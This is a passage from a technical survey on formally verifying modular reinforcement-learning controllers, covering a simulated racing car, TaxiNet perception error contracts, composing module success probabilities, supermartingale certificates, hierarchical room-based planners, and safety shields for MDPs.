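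They also verified a version in which the controllers receive the car's true position and heading instead of laser readings. The whole proof then took about four hours, and the entry region was 30 centimetres wide instead of 8.

The team repeated the cycle of training, region search and verification three or four times, with different reward functions, before the proof succeeded. All the results are for a simulated car whose laser model leaves out reflections, the same weakness that caused verified controllers to fail in 2019.

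For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks on one complete track, using up to 256 neurons per layer for the laser version. None of them completed a lap safely, whereas the modules learned quickly and reliably. The team acknowledges that a larger network or a different reward might have worked. Modules made learning easier on that track, but because no single network succeeded, the experiment doesn't show how hard a successful one would have been to verify.

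### Generalising by induction over size

A straight can be a hundred metres long, so the verifier can't simply analyse it from end to end. A set of states that the car never leaves would solve this, but such a set is hard to find. For example, if the set ends at 85 centimetres from the left wall, a car at that distance that points slightly to the right will drift out of the set before the controller brings it back.

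Ivanov and colleagues therefore used a recurrent set, which the car may leave as long as it returns. The verifier proved that the car reaches this set from the entry region. It also proved that a car starting in the set returns to it after some number of steps, having moved forward by at least a fixed distance and stayed inside a slightly wider safe region. By induction, the car can repeat this as often as the length of the straight requires. Proving this repeatable step took less than three minutes.

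This works because the laser readings on a straight depend only on the car's heading and its distance from the side walls, not on how far it has come. In the version without a laser, the network receives the distances to the next corner, which grow with the length of the straight. The team capped these distances at five metres, so that a long straight and a very long one give the network the same inputs. Without the cap, each new length could produce inputs that were new to the network and not covered by the proof.

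Policies written as programs can also generalise across task sizes, because a loop can run any number of times. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala et al., 2020) takes this approach. According to Ivanov and colleagues, simple policies such as programs and decision trees sometimes perform as well as neural networks but typically don't work well with laser readings.

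### Perception networks that are too large to verify

The 2021 proof passes sets of laser readings through small networks. This is not feasible for a network that processes camera images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measure how often such a network errs instead of analysing its internal computations. They divide the environment into conditions, such as bright and dark lighting, and collect labelled sensor readings for each. For every true state, they count how often the network reports each possible state and use the resulting frequencies as probabilities. Combined with the controller and the equations of motion, these probabilities give a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choice of actions.

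A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps. Watson and colleagues summarise it by a matrix A and a vector b. The entry A(s, s′) is the probability of starting in state s and finishing in s′ without an error, and b(s) is the probability that an error occurs on the way. Two scenarios in a row then have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part adds the errors of the first scenario to those of the second, weighted by where the first one ends. Computing the summaries took 80 seconds for one case study and 361 seconds for the other on an ordinary laptop. After that, a new sequence only requires multiplying matrices.

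For sequences not known in advance, the interface is a condition φ on the probabilities of being in each state. Suppose that, whenever φ holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error is at most ε and φ holds again for the runs that survive. If this is true of every scenario on the list, any sequence of k scenarios has an error probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The proof is again by induction, this time over k. In an example from Watson and colleagues, a scenario can start in one of two states, with an error probability of 0.2 from the first and 0.1 from the second. φ requires that neither state is the starting state with probability above 0.7, so the error probability in one scenario is at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 (the printed bound of 0.15 is too low). The runs that finish without an error satisfy φ again, so the same bound applies to the next scenario. Over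 ten scenarios, the probability of an error is therefore at most 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 percent.

The first case study is TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of the taxiway. An error occurs when the aircraft drifts more than eight metres from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. The second case study is a simplified racing car on a grid, whose network estimates its state from 21 laser distance measurements.

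The table gives worst-case error probabilities for two kinds of starting condition. In the "centred" column, the vehicle has at least a 0.9 probability of starting in the middle and pointing straight ahead. In the "right" column, it has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the right-hand side.

| Sequence | Centred | Right |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet: bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| TaxiNet: bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
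| TaxiNet: dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Car: four right turns | 0.069 | 0.213 |
| Car: four left turns | 0.338 | 0.804 |
| Car: right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.513 |
| Car: four straights | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pooling the bright and dark images gives an error probability of 0.307 for the centred aircraft. This average doesn't show that the system works fairly well by day but fails badly in the dark.

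The bounds for arbitrary sequences are much weaker. For tracks with left turns, right turns and straights in any order, the smallest ε that worked was 0.74, which permits an error probability of 99.5 percent after four segments. Without left turns, ε fell to 0.13, which permits about 43 percent after four segments. On straights alone, ε was zero, so the bound is zero for any number of segments. Watson and colleagues advise treating the high probabilities with caution because their models are so coarse.

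The method can handle a perception network of any size, but it relies on several assumptions. The engineers wrote the car's controller by hand, and it always has correct information about which segment the car is in. The method treats the measured frequencies as exact, with no allowance for small samples. The Markov chain also treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent once the state and condition are fixed. In practice, pictures taken a moment apart look much alike, so a shadow that causes one error may cause many in a row.

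### Training modules for whatever comes next

A module trained only to finish its own segment may leave the car close to a wall and facing it. The 2021 reward function discouraged this, but Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) object in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* that designing such rewards takes a lot of human time and expertise. They instead train the modules in a game against an adversary, which chooses the next segment whenever the car completes one and tries to minimize the total reward.

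The adversary doesn't need a network of its own. Let V(s, r) be the reward the modules can expect from state s if segment r comes next. The value of finishing a segment in state s is then

min over r of V(s, r).

A module trained with this value learns to finish in a state from which even the worst next segment is manageable. In the racing example, it learns to straighten the car before the exit.

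Jothimurugan and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm, including one that trains the modules in parallel. In the first test, a robot moves through a series of identical rooms, each with three exits, and the adversary decides which exit it must take. Modules trained separately sometimes left through the left half of a doorway, which made the right-hand exit of the next room hard to reach. The second test used the racing car on up to 25 segments. Some test sequences were random, and others came from a search for sequences the modules could not complete. Both versions did better than four other training methods, including one similar to the 2021 approach but without its specially designed rewards. The parallel version did somewhat worse than the other.

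The evidence is empirical. The algorithm provably converges to the best policy for the game if there are finitely many states and actions, but the racing car has continuous ones. Even the best policy may be unsafe, because it maximises a discounted reward. Tests can also cover only a tiny share of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ sequences of 25 segments. Modules trained this way would still need entry regions, exit regions and a verifier. They might need fewer attempts to pass verification, though Jothimurugan and colleagues did not test this.

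### Combining controllers that already exist

Given several trained controllers and a particular task, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, search for an order in which the controllers provably complete the task. In their examples, a drone has one controller for each region it may have to visit. The task is a formula in temporal logic, such as "visit regions 1 and 2 in any order and avoid regions 3 and 4 until then".

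A program turns the formula into a diagram whose states record how much of the task is complete. The search starts at the diagram's first state and tries one transition at a time. For each transition, it computes the sets of states the drone could reach under a suitable controller. The transition is verified if these sets avoid the forbidden regions and one of them lies entirely inside the target. That set becomes the starting set for the next controller. If a transition fails, the search backs up and tries another path.

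For the task above, the search found that visiting region 2 and then region 1 works from every permitted start, with three steps for each visit. A second task allowed the drone to visit either region. Verification failed for the region 1 controller, which was deliberately trained on only 100 examples instead of 16,000, but succeeded for the region 2 controller. A third task required reaching region 1 before region 2, and the search found no solution because the drone entered region 2 on the way to region 1.

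A failed search doesn't prove that no safe order exists, because the computed sets are larger than the real ones and the search doesn't cover every combination of controllers and switching times. The drone model is linear, and its controllers learned by imitating a planning algorithm instead of by reinforcement learning. The method works for networks trained in any way, though.

The proof covers one task on one map, so a new map requires a new search. But the modules don't have to share an entry region. Each module only has to work from the states in which the previous one actually finishes, which is easier than working after every possible predecessor. This suits a robot that receives its map before it sets off, if it has time for the search. The racing car has no map, so its modules must work in any order.

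### A sixth kind of segment

The 2021 guarantee holds only until the car reaches a segment that is not on the list, such as a 100-degree corner or a narrower corridor. In principle, adding a sixth kind of segment requires only a new module, a proof that it takes the car from the common entry region to a suitable exit region, and a few comparisons between boxes. The other five proofs would remain valid if the car always identified its current segment correctly.

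If the controller uses a mode predictor, the five existing proofs no longer hold once a sixth kind of segment is added. The predictor is part of the controller in all five proofs, and it has to be retrained to recognize the sixth kind. The engineer would therefore have to repeat the whole verification, which took 36,500 hours the first time. A new segment may also need a different entry region, for example if the car must pass through a doorway off to one side. The other modules would then have to bring the car into a region that suits all six.

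Verifying corners of every angle between 80 and 100 degrees would be harder still, since no finite list contains them all. The verifier could treat the angle as another unknown with a range, but it would have to slice that range too. For the 90-degree and 120-degree turns, slicing the distance travelled since the last segment multiplied the number of slices by 50.

The published methods do not remove this limit. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that the user must supply a fixed set of subtasks, and suggest combining their training with algorithms that discover subtasks automatically. Watson and colleagues' method requires an expert to list the conditions, as well as a dataset for each one.

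### An obstacle across two segments

Composition also requires that one segment affect another only through the car's state at the boundary. A cart parked across the boundary, which neither segment's proof includes, breaks this requirement. The car might swerve around the cart and leave the first segment outside the exit region, or it might enter the next segment with the cart directly ahead.

Even an empty track can violate the rule if its corners are too close together. In the published coordinates, a 90-degree turn has five metres of corridor before its inner corner and 6.5 metres after it, so the inner corners of two consecutive right turns are 11.5 metres apart. In a building where they are only six metres apart, the laser could detect the second corner while the car was still in the first turn, and the readings would differ from those in the proof.

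An engineer can move the boundary so that the cart lies inside a single segment, or define a new segment that includes the whole obstructed stretch. Both solutions lengthen the list. If an obstacle can appear at any of the 25 possible joins between two segments, the list could grow from five entries to 30, even if the obstacle always has the same shape and position. The engineer can instead add the obstacle's position to the interface, so that the first module's guarantee covers the cart as well as the car. The verifier must then handle more unknowns in every segment. If a second car drives from segment to segment, the verifier would also need an assumption about how that car moves.

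### Interfaces that no controller can meet

The two conditions can also conflict with each other. Suppose that a module must accept any car within w centimetres of the ideal line, and that its steering reduces the initial offset to a fraction c by the end of the segment. Uneven ground and steering errors can add up to d centimetres. The car is then ready for the next segment only if

c·w + d ≤ w, or equivalently w ≥ d / (1 − c).

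With c = ½ and d = 2 centimetres, the entry region must extend at least 4 centimetres to either side. If a sharp turn is safe only within 3 centimetres of the ideal line, this controller has no valid interface, but a controller with c below ⅓ would have one. If d is larger than 3 centimetres, even a controller with c = 0 would fail, so training could not help.

The common entry region in the 2021 proof extends 4 centimetres either side of its centre, and the car model has no disturbances. A real car that unavoidably strays 5 centimetres from the centre by the end of a segment would end outside that region. Overestimation in the computed sets has the same effect as a disturbance, so a proof can fail even when the car would end inside the region.

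One remedy is to insert a separate policy that moves the car from wherever one module finishes to a good starting state for the next. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that this fails if a poorly trained module leaves the system where no such move is possible. Another remedy is to restrict the order of the segments, though the guarantee then covers fewer tracks. For example, requiring a long straight before every sharp turn would give the car room to settle, and the adversary that Jothimurugan and colleagues use in training can obey such rules.

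A worst-case proof fails altogether if the car sometimes misses the entry region, even if it usually reaches it. Watson and colleagues make the same objection to contracts for perception networks, because a contract gives no measure of safety when the network breaks it. Estimating how often the car misses the entry region, and what happens when it does, requires probabilities.

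## How do the failure probabilities of modules combine?

The usual way to estimate the probability that a sequence of modules succeeds is to multiply the modules' success probabilities. If each of twenty modules succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so almost one run in five may fail. For the whole run to succeed with probability 0.95, each module must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.9974, which allows one failure in about 390 attempts.

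Such a guarantee needs a limit on the number of modules in a run, whereas the worst-case interface proofs for the racing car cover tracks of any length.

### Where each module starts

Suppose a module for right turns succeeds with probability 0.999 if the car enters in the middle of the hallway, but only 0.90 if it enters close to the wall (the figures are invented). An engineer who starts every test with the car in the middle will measure 0.999 and predict a 0.98 probability of completing twenty turns. In use, each turn leaves the car close to the wall three times out of ten. The average success probability per turn is then 0.969, and the probability of completing twenty turns is only about 0.54. If the car always entered close to the wall, that probability would be 0.12.

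Testing from random starting positions doesn't solve the problem. If a tenth of the entry region is close to the wall, tests spread evenly over the region give an average success probability of 0.989 per turn, which implies 0.80 for twenty turns. The actual probability is still 0.54, because the previous module determines where the car enters.

Multiplication is valid if each module's bound holds from every state in which the module may start:

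P(all n modules succeed) ≥ p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

The failures don't have to be independent. The next module succeeds with at least its stated probability wherever the previous one leaves the car, so its average success probability over all possible entry states can't be lower than that.

"State" must include everything that affects the outcome and lasts from one module to the next. For example, suppose one module fails whenever the wind is from the west and another whenever it is from the east, on a site where each wind blows on half the days. The wind stays the same all day, so one module always fails and no run succeeds. Yet each module succeeds half the time, so the product of their success probabilities is 0.25. If the wind is part of the state, each module has an entry state from which it always fails, and the bound is correctly 0.

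### Splitting a target among the modules

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) turns the product rule into a planning method. The engineer gives each module c an entry set, an exit set and a time limit, and reinforcement learning produces its policy. The module succeeds if it brings the system into the exit set within the time limit. Its target, p_c, is the lowest probability of success allowed from any state in the entry set.

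Each module's exit set must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside every other module's entry set, so that the modules that can run next don't depend on where in its exit set the last module stopped. All the environment states in which the same modules can start become a single state of a parametric MDP, which also has a goal state and a failure state. Its actions are the modules. With probability p_c, choosing module c leads to the state that contains c's exit set, and with probability 1 − p_c it leads to the failure state. This model stays small even if the environment has continuous states and complicated physics.

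A planner chooses which module to run in each state of the small model. Neary and colleagues prove that if every module meets its target from every entry state, any planner reaches the goal in the real environment with at least the probability it has in the model. The proof follows a path through the model one module at a time. Suppose the real system completes the first few modules with at least the model's probability. It then starts the next module somewhere in that module's entry set. The distribution of this starting point is unknown, but the module meets its target from every entry state, so the real system also completes the longer path with at least the model's probability. Adding up all the paths to the goal gives the theorem. A module's policy may use memory, but only of what has happened since the module started.

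The theorem also works in reverse, as a way to divide an overall target into module targets. With δ as the permitted probability of failure, the task is to

minimise Σ p_c subject to: some planner reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − δ.

The targets and the planner are both unknown, and the constraints multiply them together, so this is a bilinear program. Neary and colleagues used a commercial solver that finds the global optimum. For a route of four modules and an overall target of 0.95, the best solution sets a target of 0.95^(1/4), or about 0.987, for each module on the route and 0 for all others. Shorter routes are better because every extra module adds almost 1 to the sum.

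The targets change as the modules train. A program repeatedly trains the module furthest below its target, estimates that module's new probability of success, and solves the optimisation again. Each estimate becomes a lower limit on the module's target, since there is no point in requiring less than the module already achieves. If two of the four modules practically never fail, the other two each need a success probability of only √0.95, or about 0.975. Once a module has used up its training budget, its estimate also becomes an upper limit, and the solver has to raise the other modules' targets or find another route. The loop ends when the predicted probability reaches the overall target or when no set of targets can work. If no set works, the engineer can lower the overall target, allow more training, or divide the task into smaller pieces.

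### Through the labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth of rooms, some of which contain lava that ends the run. In the simplest version, an agent on a grid can turn left, turn right or move forward, and one action in ten has the effect of a different action. Each of the 12 modules crosses a room, and the agent has to reach the goal with probability 0.95.

The shortest route runs straight down through the lava rooms and uses four modules. After 600,000 training steps, their targets were 0.97, 0.97, 1.0 and 1.0. One of the modules with a 0.97 target never got past 0.88, because the agent sometimes slipped into the lava. When this module reached its limit of 500,000 steps, the program switched to a five-module route around the lava, with a target of 0.99 for each module, and trained those modules until they met the overall target. The program did not train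 modules outside these two routes.

The whole process took fewer than two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy trained on the complete labyrinth. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the modules have predefined entry and exit sets that the single policy lacks.

The same switch happened in two harder versions. In one, the agent saw only a small colour image of its surroundings. The module in the lava room reached a success probability of 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the route, below the target of 0.95. In the other, a ball rolled through the labyrinth in a physics simulator. The modules met the target after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after more than 13 million.

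A last experiment varied the layout. The team built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and gave each module a position measured from that module's entry point instead of the labyrinth's start. The first labyrinth required three modules and 150,000 training steps. The second reused two of those modules and needed one new one, and its measured success rate agreed with the prediction. For the fourth, the program assembled a route entirely from existing modules and predicted, without taking any steps in that labyrinth, that the route would meet the 0.95 target.

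*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier version of the framework on grid and rolling-ball labyrinths. That version assumed that the agent can observe its full state. The 2023 version does not, but it still needs a signal that a module has reached its exit set. The simulator provided this signal in the image experiment, while the racing car relied on its exit detectors.

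### What 300 runs can establish

The theorem requires a lower bound that holds from every entry state, but the labyrinth experiments used estimates. After each round of training, Neary and colleagues ran the module 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and took the share of successes, which is an average over the entry set, like the 0.989 in the hallway example. They describe the estimates as rough, especially for the rolling ball, whose entry sets contain infinitely many positions and speeds. The predictions made from these estimates closely matched the success rates they measured for the complete system.

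The sample is also small for a target this high. If each of the five modules on the safe route completed 300 runs without a failure, the results would support an overall probability of only about 0.90 with 99 percent confidence. Supporting 0.95 would take 606 failure-free runs per module, or 3,030 in total, even if all entry states were equally difficult. Testing the complete route directly would take only 90 failure-free runs. However, the 3,030 module runs would remain valid for any route of up to five of these modules.

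Testing after every round of training also favours lucky results, much as testing many candidate policies on the same sample does. A module whose true success probability stays at 0.985 has about a 34 percent chance of passing a 300-run test for a target of 0.99. Over five rounds, its chance of passing at least once is about seven in eight. Testing on a fresh set of runs after training would remove this bias.

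### A certificate for every edge

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, prove each module's probability of success instead of estimating it. Their method starts from a logical specification in SpectRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019. It has four constructions:

- "achieve b" means reaching a state where b is true.
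- "φ ensuring b" means completing task φ while visiting only states where b is true.
- "φ₁; φ₂" means completing φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means completing at least one of the two.

Every such task is complete after a finite time, so the language cannot express a task like patrolling two rooms forever.

A program translates the formula into a graph without loops. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task: getting from one region to the next without entering an unsafe state. For example, "(achieve loading bay or achieve stockroom); achieve exit" gives two routes from the start to the exit. Earlier methods trained a policy for each edge, using rewards derived from the formula, but could not guarantee that the combined policy satisfied the formula.

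Žikelić and colleagues train each edge's policy together with a certificate, a function V called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It comes with three constants, γ between 0 and 1, δ above 0 and λ above 1, and has to meet these conditions:

1. V is never negative, and it is at least δ everywhere outside the target region.
2. V is at most 1 on every starting state.
3. V is at least λ on every unsafe state.
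4. From any state outside the target where V is at most λ, the expected value of V after one step is at most γ·V.

As with the supermartingales introduced at the start, V begins at 1 or less, so the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. Here V must also decrease on average, so the system can't stay outside the target forever with V below λ. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

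The main theorem improves this bound. If no step moves the system further than Δ, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, then V can rise by at most L·Δ in one step. Climbing from 1 to λ takes at least about N = (λ − 1)/(L·Δ) steps, rounded down, and all the while V tends to shrink by the factor γ. This gives

P(failure) ≤ γᴺ / λ.

With λ = 100, γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, N is 198 and the bound drops from 1 percent to about 0.14 percent. Certifying 99.9 percent safety requires a λ of 1,000 with the old bound and a little over 110 with the new one. A smaller λ is easier to satisfy because V doesn't have to rise as high at the unsafe states.

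Both the policy and V are neural networks, trained in a loop with a verifier. The verifier checks the fourth condition at the points of a fine grid and requires a safety margin large enough to guarantee the condition at every state between them. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how sharply the networks and the equations of motion can respond to small changes. For the second and third conditions, the verifier computes bounds on V over whole grid cells. Points that fail a check go back into the training data. A finished certificate covers every state in the starting region, so the products are valid without any assumption about where the previous policy stopped.

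The program works through the graph from the start and records the best proven probability of reaching each vertex. Suppose the overall target is 0.91, and the program has proved a success probability of 0.98 for the edge to the loading bay and 0.90 for the edge to the stockroom. No route through the stockroom can meet the target, so the program doesn't train a policy from there to the exit. If it proves 0.93 for the edge from the loading bay to the exit, the route is guaranteed to succeed with probability 0.98 × 0.93, or about 0.911, and the task is solved.

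These proofs cover runs of unlimited length. Yang and colleagues show that such guarantees are impossible for a learner that knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Žikelić and colleagues instead assume that the engineer knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the random disturbances, and that the disturbances at different steps are independent. A wind that blows from one side for a whole run would violate the independence assumption unless the state included the wind.

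### Nine rooms and a guarantee of 33 percent

The only experiment simulates a point moving through a three-by-three grid of rooms, with a random disturbance at every step. Walls separate some of the rooms. A single policy for the whole trip from one corner to the opposite corner occasionally hit a wall, and the method found no certificate for it.

In the modular version, each vertex of the graph was a small square in the centre of a room. Within a limit of four hours per edge, the method certified nine edges, with probabilities between 57.7 and 75.1 percent. The best certified route uses three policies, and its guarantee is the product of their bounds, 33.0 percent.

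The proof therefore allows for failure in two runs out of three, although none of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted hit a wall. They acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee tight bounds. If the bound for each edge is somewhat too low, the bound for the route can be far too low, because the edge bounds are multiplied together. If each of the three policies really succeeded 99 percent of the time, the route would succeed in about 97 percent of runs. Proving a 95 percent success rate for a three-edge route would require proving about 98.3 percent for each edge, well above the best result in the experiment.

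### A map of rooms

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirement to know the equations. The environment is a map whose vertices are rooms. Each room is an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, and the engineer can only run it in a simulator. The same room may appear at several places on the map. For each door in each room, deep reinforcement learning trains a policy to leave through that door without entering an unsafe state, and a planner then chooses which doors to take.

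The planner has to remember which door the agent came in by. If a room has a hazard in the middle, an agent that enters from the left may have to leave by a different door than one that enters from the right. Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering the previous room is enough for the best possible planner.

They use the policy's average success over a fixed distribution of starting states for each door, whereas the other two methods use a bound that holds from every entry state. Multiplying these averages is correct because the model draws a new starting state each time the agent enters a room, and how the agent left the last room affects that draw only through the choice of door. For the hallway car, this would be true only if its position at the start of a turn depended on nothing but the kind of turn before it. A car that takes one corner badly and is still out of position at the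 next would violate the assumption.

The probabilities are also discounted. If the agent leaves a room after i steps, the success counts as γⁱ, and since γⁱ · γʲ = γⁱ⁺ʲ, these values multiply along a route just as probabilities do. The discounted value is never higher than the true probability of success, but it can be much lower. An agent that always reaches its target after exactly 50 steps has a value of only 0.61 if γ = 0.99.

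To calculate a room's value, Delgrange and colleagues learn an abstract model of the room. One network assigns every real state to one of finitely many abstract states, and training fits the transition probabilities between abstract states. They train the policy at the same time, giving it only the abstract state as input. The policy in the model is therefore the one that training produced, unlike the small controllers that Hudák and colleagues built to imitate a trained network.

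The abstract model is only approximately right, and its error L is the average distance between its predictions for one step and what really happens. If training runs have an average length of H steps, the policy's true value in the room differs from its value in the model by at most

L · H / (1 − γ).

L can be estimated as 1 minus the average probability that the model assigned to the transitions in a long simulated run. The number of steps determines the estimate's accuracy and confidence, and these give a PAC bound on the error in the room's value.

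This bound is useful only if L is very small. With H = 50 and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies L by 5,000, so L must be below 0.00001 to guarantee an error in the value under 0.05. The estimate of L also counts randomness as error. Suppose that every action works with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1, and that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The average probability it assigns to what happens is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the estimated error is 0.18 although the true error is zero. The resulting bound is 900, but the value always lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the abstract model can predict almost every step with near certainty.

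In the case study, an agent in a grid world has to reach a distant target while avoiding moving adversaries. Delgrange and colleagues divided the grid into rooms, trained a policy and an abstract model for each exit, and used the planner to combine them. The combined controller reached the target with high probability, and its measured performance was close to the planner's prediction. This agreement is experimental evidence, separate from the PAC bound, that the abstract models were accurate. A single policy trained with the same basic learning algorithm (a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-term value of each action) never learned to reach the target, even with extra rewards to guide it.

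### When the map or a room changes

The three methods differ in what the engineer has to supply and in how much work a change causes.

| | Neary and colleagues | Žikelić and colleagues | Delgrange and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | entry and exit sets, a signal that a module has finished | equations of motion, distribution of disturbances, unsafe regions | the map, the doors, a simulator of each room |
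| A module's success | estimated from sampled runs | proved from every entry state | calculated in a learned model, with a PAC bound on the error |
| Condition for multiplying | the estimate holds from every entry state | none beyond the certificates | entry states follow a fixed distribution for each door |
| New map, same rooms | solve the small MDP again | multiply the certified edges along new routes | solve the planner again and check the entrance distributions |
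| Same map, one new room | retest or retrain that room's modules | new policies and certificates for the edges through it | new policies and models for that room |

All three methods can handle a new map with little extra work, which Neary and colleagues demonstrate most clearly, using four labyrinths. In Žikelić and colleagues' method, a certificate should carry over if the room, its walls and the disturbances are the same apart from a shift of coordinates, though they didn't test this. In Delgrange and colleagues' method, a new map may change where agents enter a room, and therefore the average that the planner uses. To make rooms reusable, they estimate the entrance distributions with a planner that chooses doors at random, but the final planner may take different routes.

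Modules help much more with changes of layout than with changes of physics. If one room changes, the engineer has to redo the work only for that room and recalculate the product. On the five-module route through the labyrinth, a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 in one module would lower the overall guarantee from 0.95 to about 0.91. But a wet floor or a worn motor affects every room. If all five modules dropped to 0.95, the guarantee would fall to 0.77, and the engineer would have to test or prove all of them again.

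When the physics varies from building to building, each module could have its own PAC bound over sampled environments, but the risks add up. If each module had the 2.7 percent bound that Schnitzer and colleagues obtained for a single policy, a route of five modules could contain at least one substandard module in up to 13.5 percent of buildings. The product would overstate the probability of success in those buildings, and none of the three methods checks for this while the system is running.

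## Can a separate safety filter adapt while the system runs?

A wet floor or a worn motor can make every module perform worse than its certified level, and the modular methods can't detect this during a run. Another strategy leaves the learned policy unverified and verifies only a shield, which checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if necessary. The proof holds for whatever action the network outputs, so the network can be any size and can be retrained without a new proof. But the shield relies on a model of the environment, so like a verified policy, it can fail when the environment doesn't match the model.

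### Building a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a safety filter, or shield. The engineer starts with a model that contains only what matters for safety. For a delivery drone, that includes its position and the wind, but not the temperature or the destination, so the model can be much smaller than one for finding the best route.

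In a worst-case shield, the model is a game without probabilities. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the model permits. An algorithm first marks all unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a dangerous state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In each remaining state, at least one action can lead only to remaining states. The shield allows only such actions, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

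A delivery robot moves across a floor divided into square cells, with an open stairwell in the middle. On a cell beside the stairwell, the action "ahead" normally moves the robot one cell further along the edge, but it may slip sideways and fall in. The action "away" moves it back from the edge, and a slip only leaves it where it was. Because "ahead" can end in a fall, the shield allows only "away". If the floor had a ledge between two stairwells, every action there could end in a fall, so the algorithm would mark the ledge itself as dangerous, even though a robot standing there has not fallen yet.

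A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace a bad choice. If the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to credit the reward to the replacement. In a simulated test, Könighofer and colleagues modelled a second drone as an opponent that tries to collide with the first. The shielded drone never crashed in training and learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

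### Allowing some risk

A worst-case shield blocks every action that could possibly lead to an accident, however unlikely. A probabilistic shield uses an MDP and a threshold ε instead. Let rₕ(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise r₀(s) is 0, and

rₕ(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) rₕ₋₁(s′).

The shield allows an action if the sum for that action is at most ε.

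Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.1 when it goes "ahead" beside the stairwell, and the threshold is 0.15. After a successful step it can move away without risk, so the action's risk is 0.1 and the shield allows it. Then somebody mops the floor, and the probability of a slip rises to 0.2. The true risk is now above the threshold, but the shield still computes 0.1 from its old model and allows the action. In 1,000 such steps, about 200 would end in a fall, although the threshold permits at most 150.

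Könighofer and colleagues tested a drone among buildings in a wind that pushed it off course 5 percent of the time. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour. With a threshold of 3 or 5 percent, it flew between the buildings, staying slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield or a threshold of zero. Choosing a suitable threshold can therefore reduce overcautious blocking, provided that some risk is acceptable.

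However, the threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. If the robot passes ten cells beside the stairwell, the shield allows "ahead" every time, because "away" would still be available afterwards. Even on a dry floor, the robot then falls with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. A stricter shield would block every action that could exceed the limit if repeated, but that can leave no action available even when safe policies exist.

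Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that the difficulty is fundamental. Their argument can be restated with two rooms. A coin flip sends the robot into room A or room B, and each room has a shortcut with a risk of 0.3 and a detour with no risk. The total risk for the run may not exceed 0.15. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms, whether A or B, has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is within the limit. A policy that takes the shortcut in either room has a total risk of 0.3, which exceeds the limit.

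When the robot is in room A and its policy selects the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B. Blocking the shortcut in A would interfere with a safe policy, while allowing it in both rooms would let an unsafe policy through. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield of this kind can guarantee the limit without interfering with a safe policy.

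The shield therefore has to fix in advance which risks to allow, for example the shortcut in A but not in B. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from the actions an agent tries, and add an exception only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. They also show why the shield shouldn't change in the middle of a run. It could add an exception for A whenever the robot was in A, and one for B whenever it was in B. Either exception is safe on its own, but together they produce a risk of 0.3. Their online shield avoids this by changing only between runs.

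In one test, a reward-seeking agent managed the power supply of a device, with a permitted risk of 5 percent. A common type of shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, blocked nothing and left the risk at 47.9 percent. The online shield allowed 84 percent of the agent's choices and kept the risk at 4.7 percent. In a small grid with slippery cells and a limit of 10 percent, the common shield was too strict. It allowed 2 percent of choices, while the online shield allowed 20 percent. These calculations all assume that the engineer knows every transition probability exactly.

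### A shield for a range of environments

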